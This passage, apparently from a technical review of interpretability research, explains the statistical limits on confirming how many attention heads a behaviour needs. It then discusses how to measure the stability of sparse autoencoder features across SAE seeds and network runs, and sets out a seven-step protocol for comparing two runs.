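Here α is the accepted probability of asserting a false claim, and D* is the average amount of evidence that one intervention can provide against the closest alternative in which the claim is false. With α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. The bound applies to any procedure that keeps the probability of asserting a false claim at or below α and is sure to confirm the true claim eventually.

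When only one set succeeds often enough, D* is the KL divergence between its success rate μ and the threshold τ:

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)]

For seed 81, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, D* is 0.043, so at least 69 interventions are needed on average. For seed 343, whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time, D* is about 0.00014 and the minimum average is about 21,000. The procedure used by He and colleagues, which has to find the right set as well as test it, took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between μ and τ roughly quadruples the minimum number of interventions.

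The usual shortcut is to test every candidate set on one batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set exceeds the threshold. In the six GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Showing that one run needs more heads than another is even harder. One successful pair shows that the first run needs at most two heads. To show that the second run needs more than two, researchers have to rule out every individual head and every pair. In larger models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all the individual heads and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out all the pairs.

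The bound also applies to only one trained network, so even unlimited interventions on seed 81 cannot show how many heads another seed will need.

### When the dictionary changes but the network does not

Attention heads are part of the network, but SAE features also depend on how the SAE was trained. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, 70% of features did not match, even though the network was identical.

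The two dictionaries were matched one-to-one by their encoder directions, and again by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share was falling only slowly as more SAEs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

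A fair comparison between two runs of a network therefore has to measure the mismatch within each run as well. For runs A and B, the steps are:

1. Choose the same layer in both runs and a fixed sample of tokens that none of the SAEs will train on.
2. Train two SAEs on run A (A1 and A2) and two on run B (B1 and B2). Use the same text, dictionary size, sparsity and training length for all four, but a different SAE seed for each.
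3. Match features by their activations on the fixed tokens, using one rule and one threshold throughout.
4. Average the shared fractions for A1 with A2 and for B1 with B2. This is the within-run agreement.
5. Average the shared fractions for the four pairs that combine an SAE from run A with one from run B. This is the between-run agreement.
6. Shuffle the tokens and repeat the matching to find how much agreement arises by chance.
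7. Compare the between-run agreement with the within-run agreement, not with 100%.

Different SAE seeds matter in step 2 because a shared seed can make dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose warn that this may have affected earlier work on Google's Gemma 2 models, where every SAE began from the same seed. Step 3 uses activations because feature directions are comparable only within a single run.

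Suppose the within-run agreement is 30% and the between-run agreement is 27%, with almost no matches by chance. Changing the run then adds only three percentage points to the share of features that fail to match, raising it from 70% to 73%. A reader who saw only the between-run figure might wrongly conclude that all 73% are specific to one run.

A simple model gives the ratio of the two figures a clearer meaning. If an SAE finds feature i with probability qᵢ in any run that has it, and sᵢ is 1 when both runs have the feature and 0 otherwise, then

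between-run agreement / within-run agreement = Σ sᵢqᵢ² / Σ qᵢ²

If all features are equally easy to find, a ratio of 27/30 means that the runs share 90% of their features. If some are easier to find than others, the ratio mainly reflects the easy ones, because a feature that an SAE finds 90% of the time counts 81 times as much as one that it finds 10% of the time. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about rare or unstable features, whether it is high or low.

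Paulo and Belrose matched SAEs trained on the same network, so their results cover only the within-run half of this comparison. The results still help in choosing an SAE. Agreement was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active features per token. It was also higher for SAEs that penalize the size of the activations than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and this penalty, found over 90% agreement.

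*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an even stronger effect of the number of active features. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across SAE seeds when 64 features were active per token, and about 56% when 128 were active. With 256, almost no features were stable at any training length tested. An SAE with 256 active features would therefore be useless for comparing runs, since its features would fail to match even if the networks were identical.

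The same paper reports that researchers can use a single SAE to predict which of its features are stable. Given a stable and an unstable feature, a predictor based on six statistics ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for one that used only how often each feature was active. This could let researchers train fewer SAEs when choosing settings, but it predicts stability across SAE seeds, not whether another run of the network has the same feature.

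Another option is to build a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, removed duplicates and built new SAEs from those that tended to recur. After further tuning, the dictionaries that reconstructed the activations better also had more stable features on average, so stability need not reduce accuracy. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead penalizes large weights during training. It reports agreement in three ways: the average similarity of each feature to its closest counterpart, the share of features for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count. The stricter count can never exceed the share above 0.7, so within-run and between-run figures are comparable only if they use the same measure.
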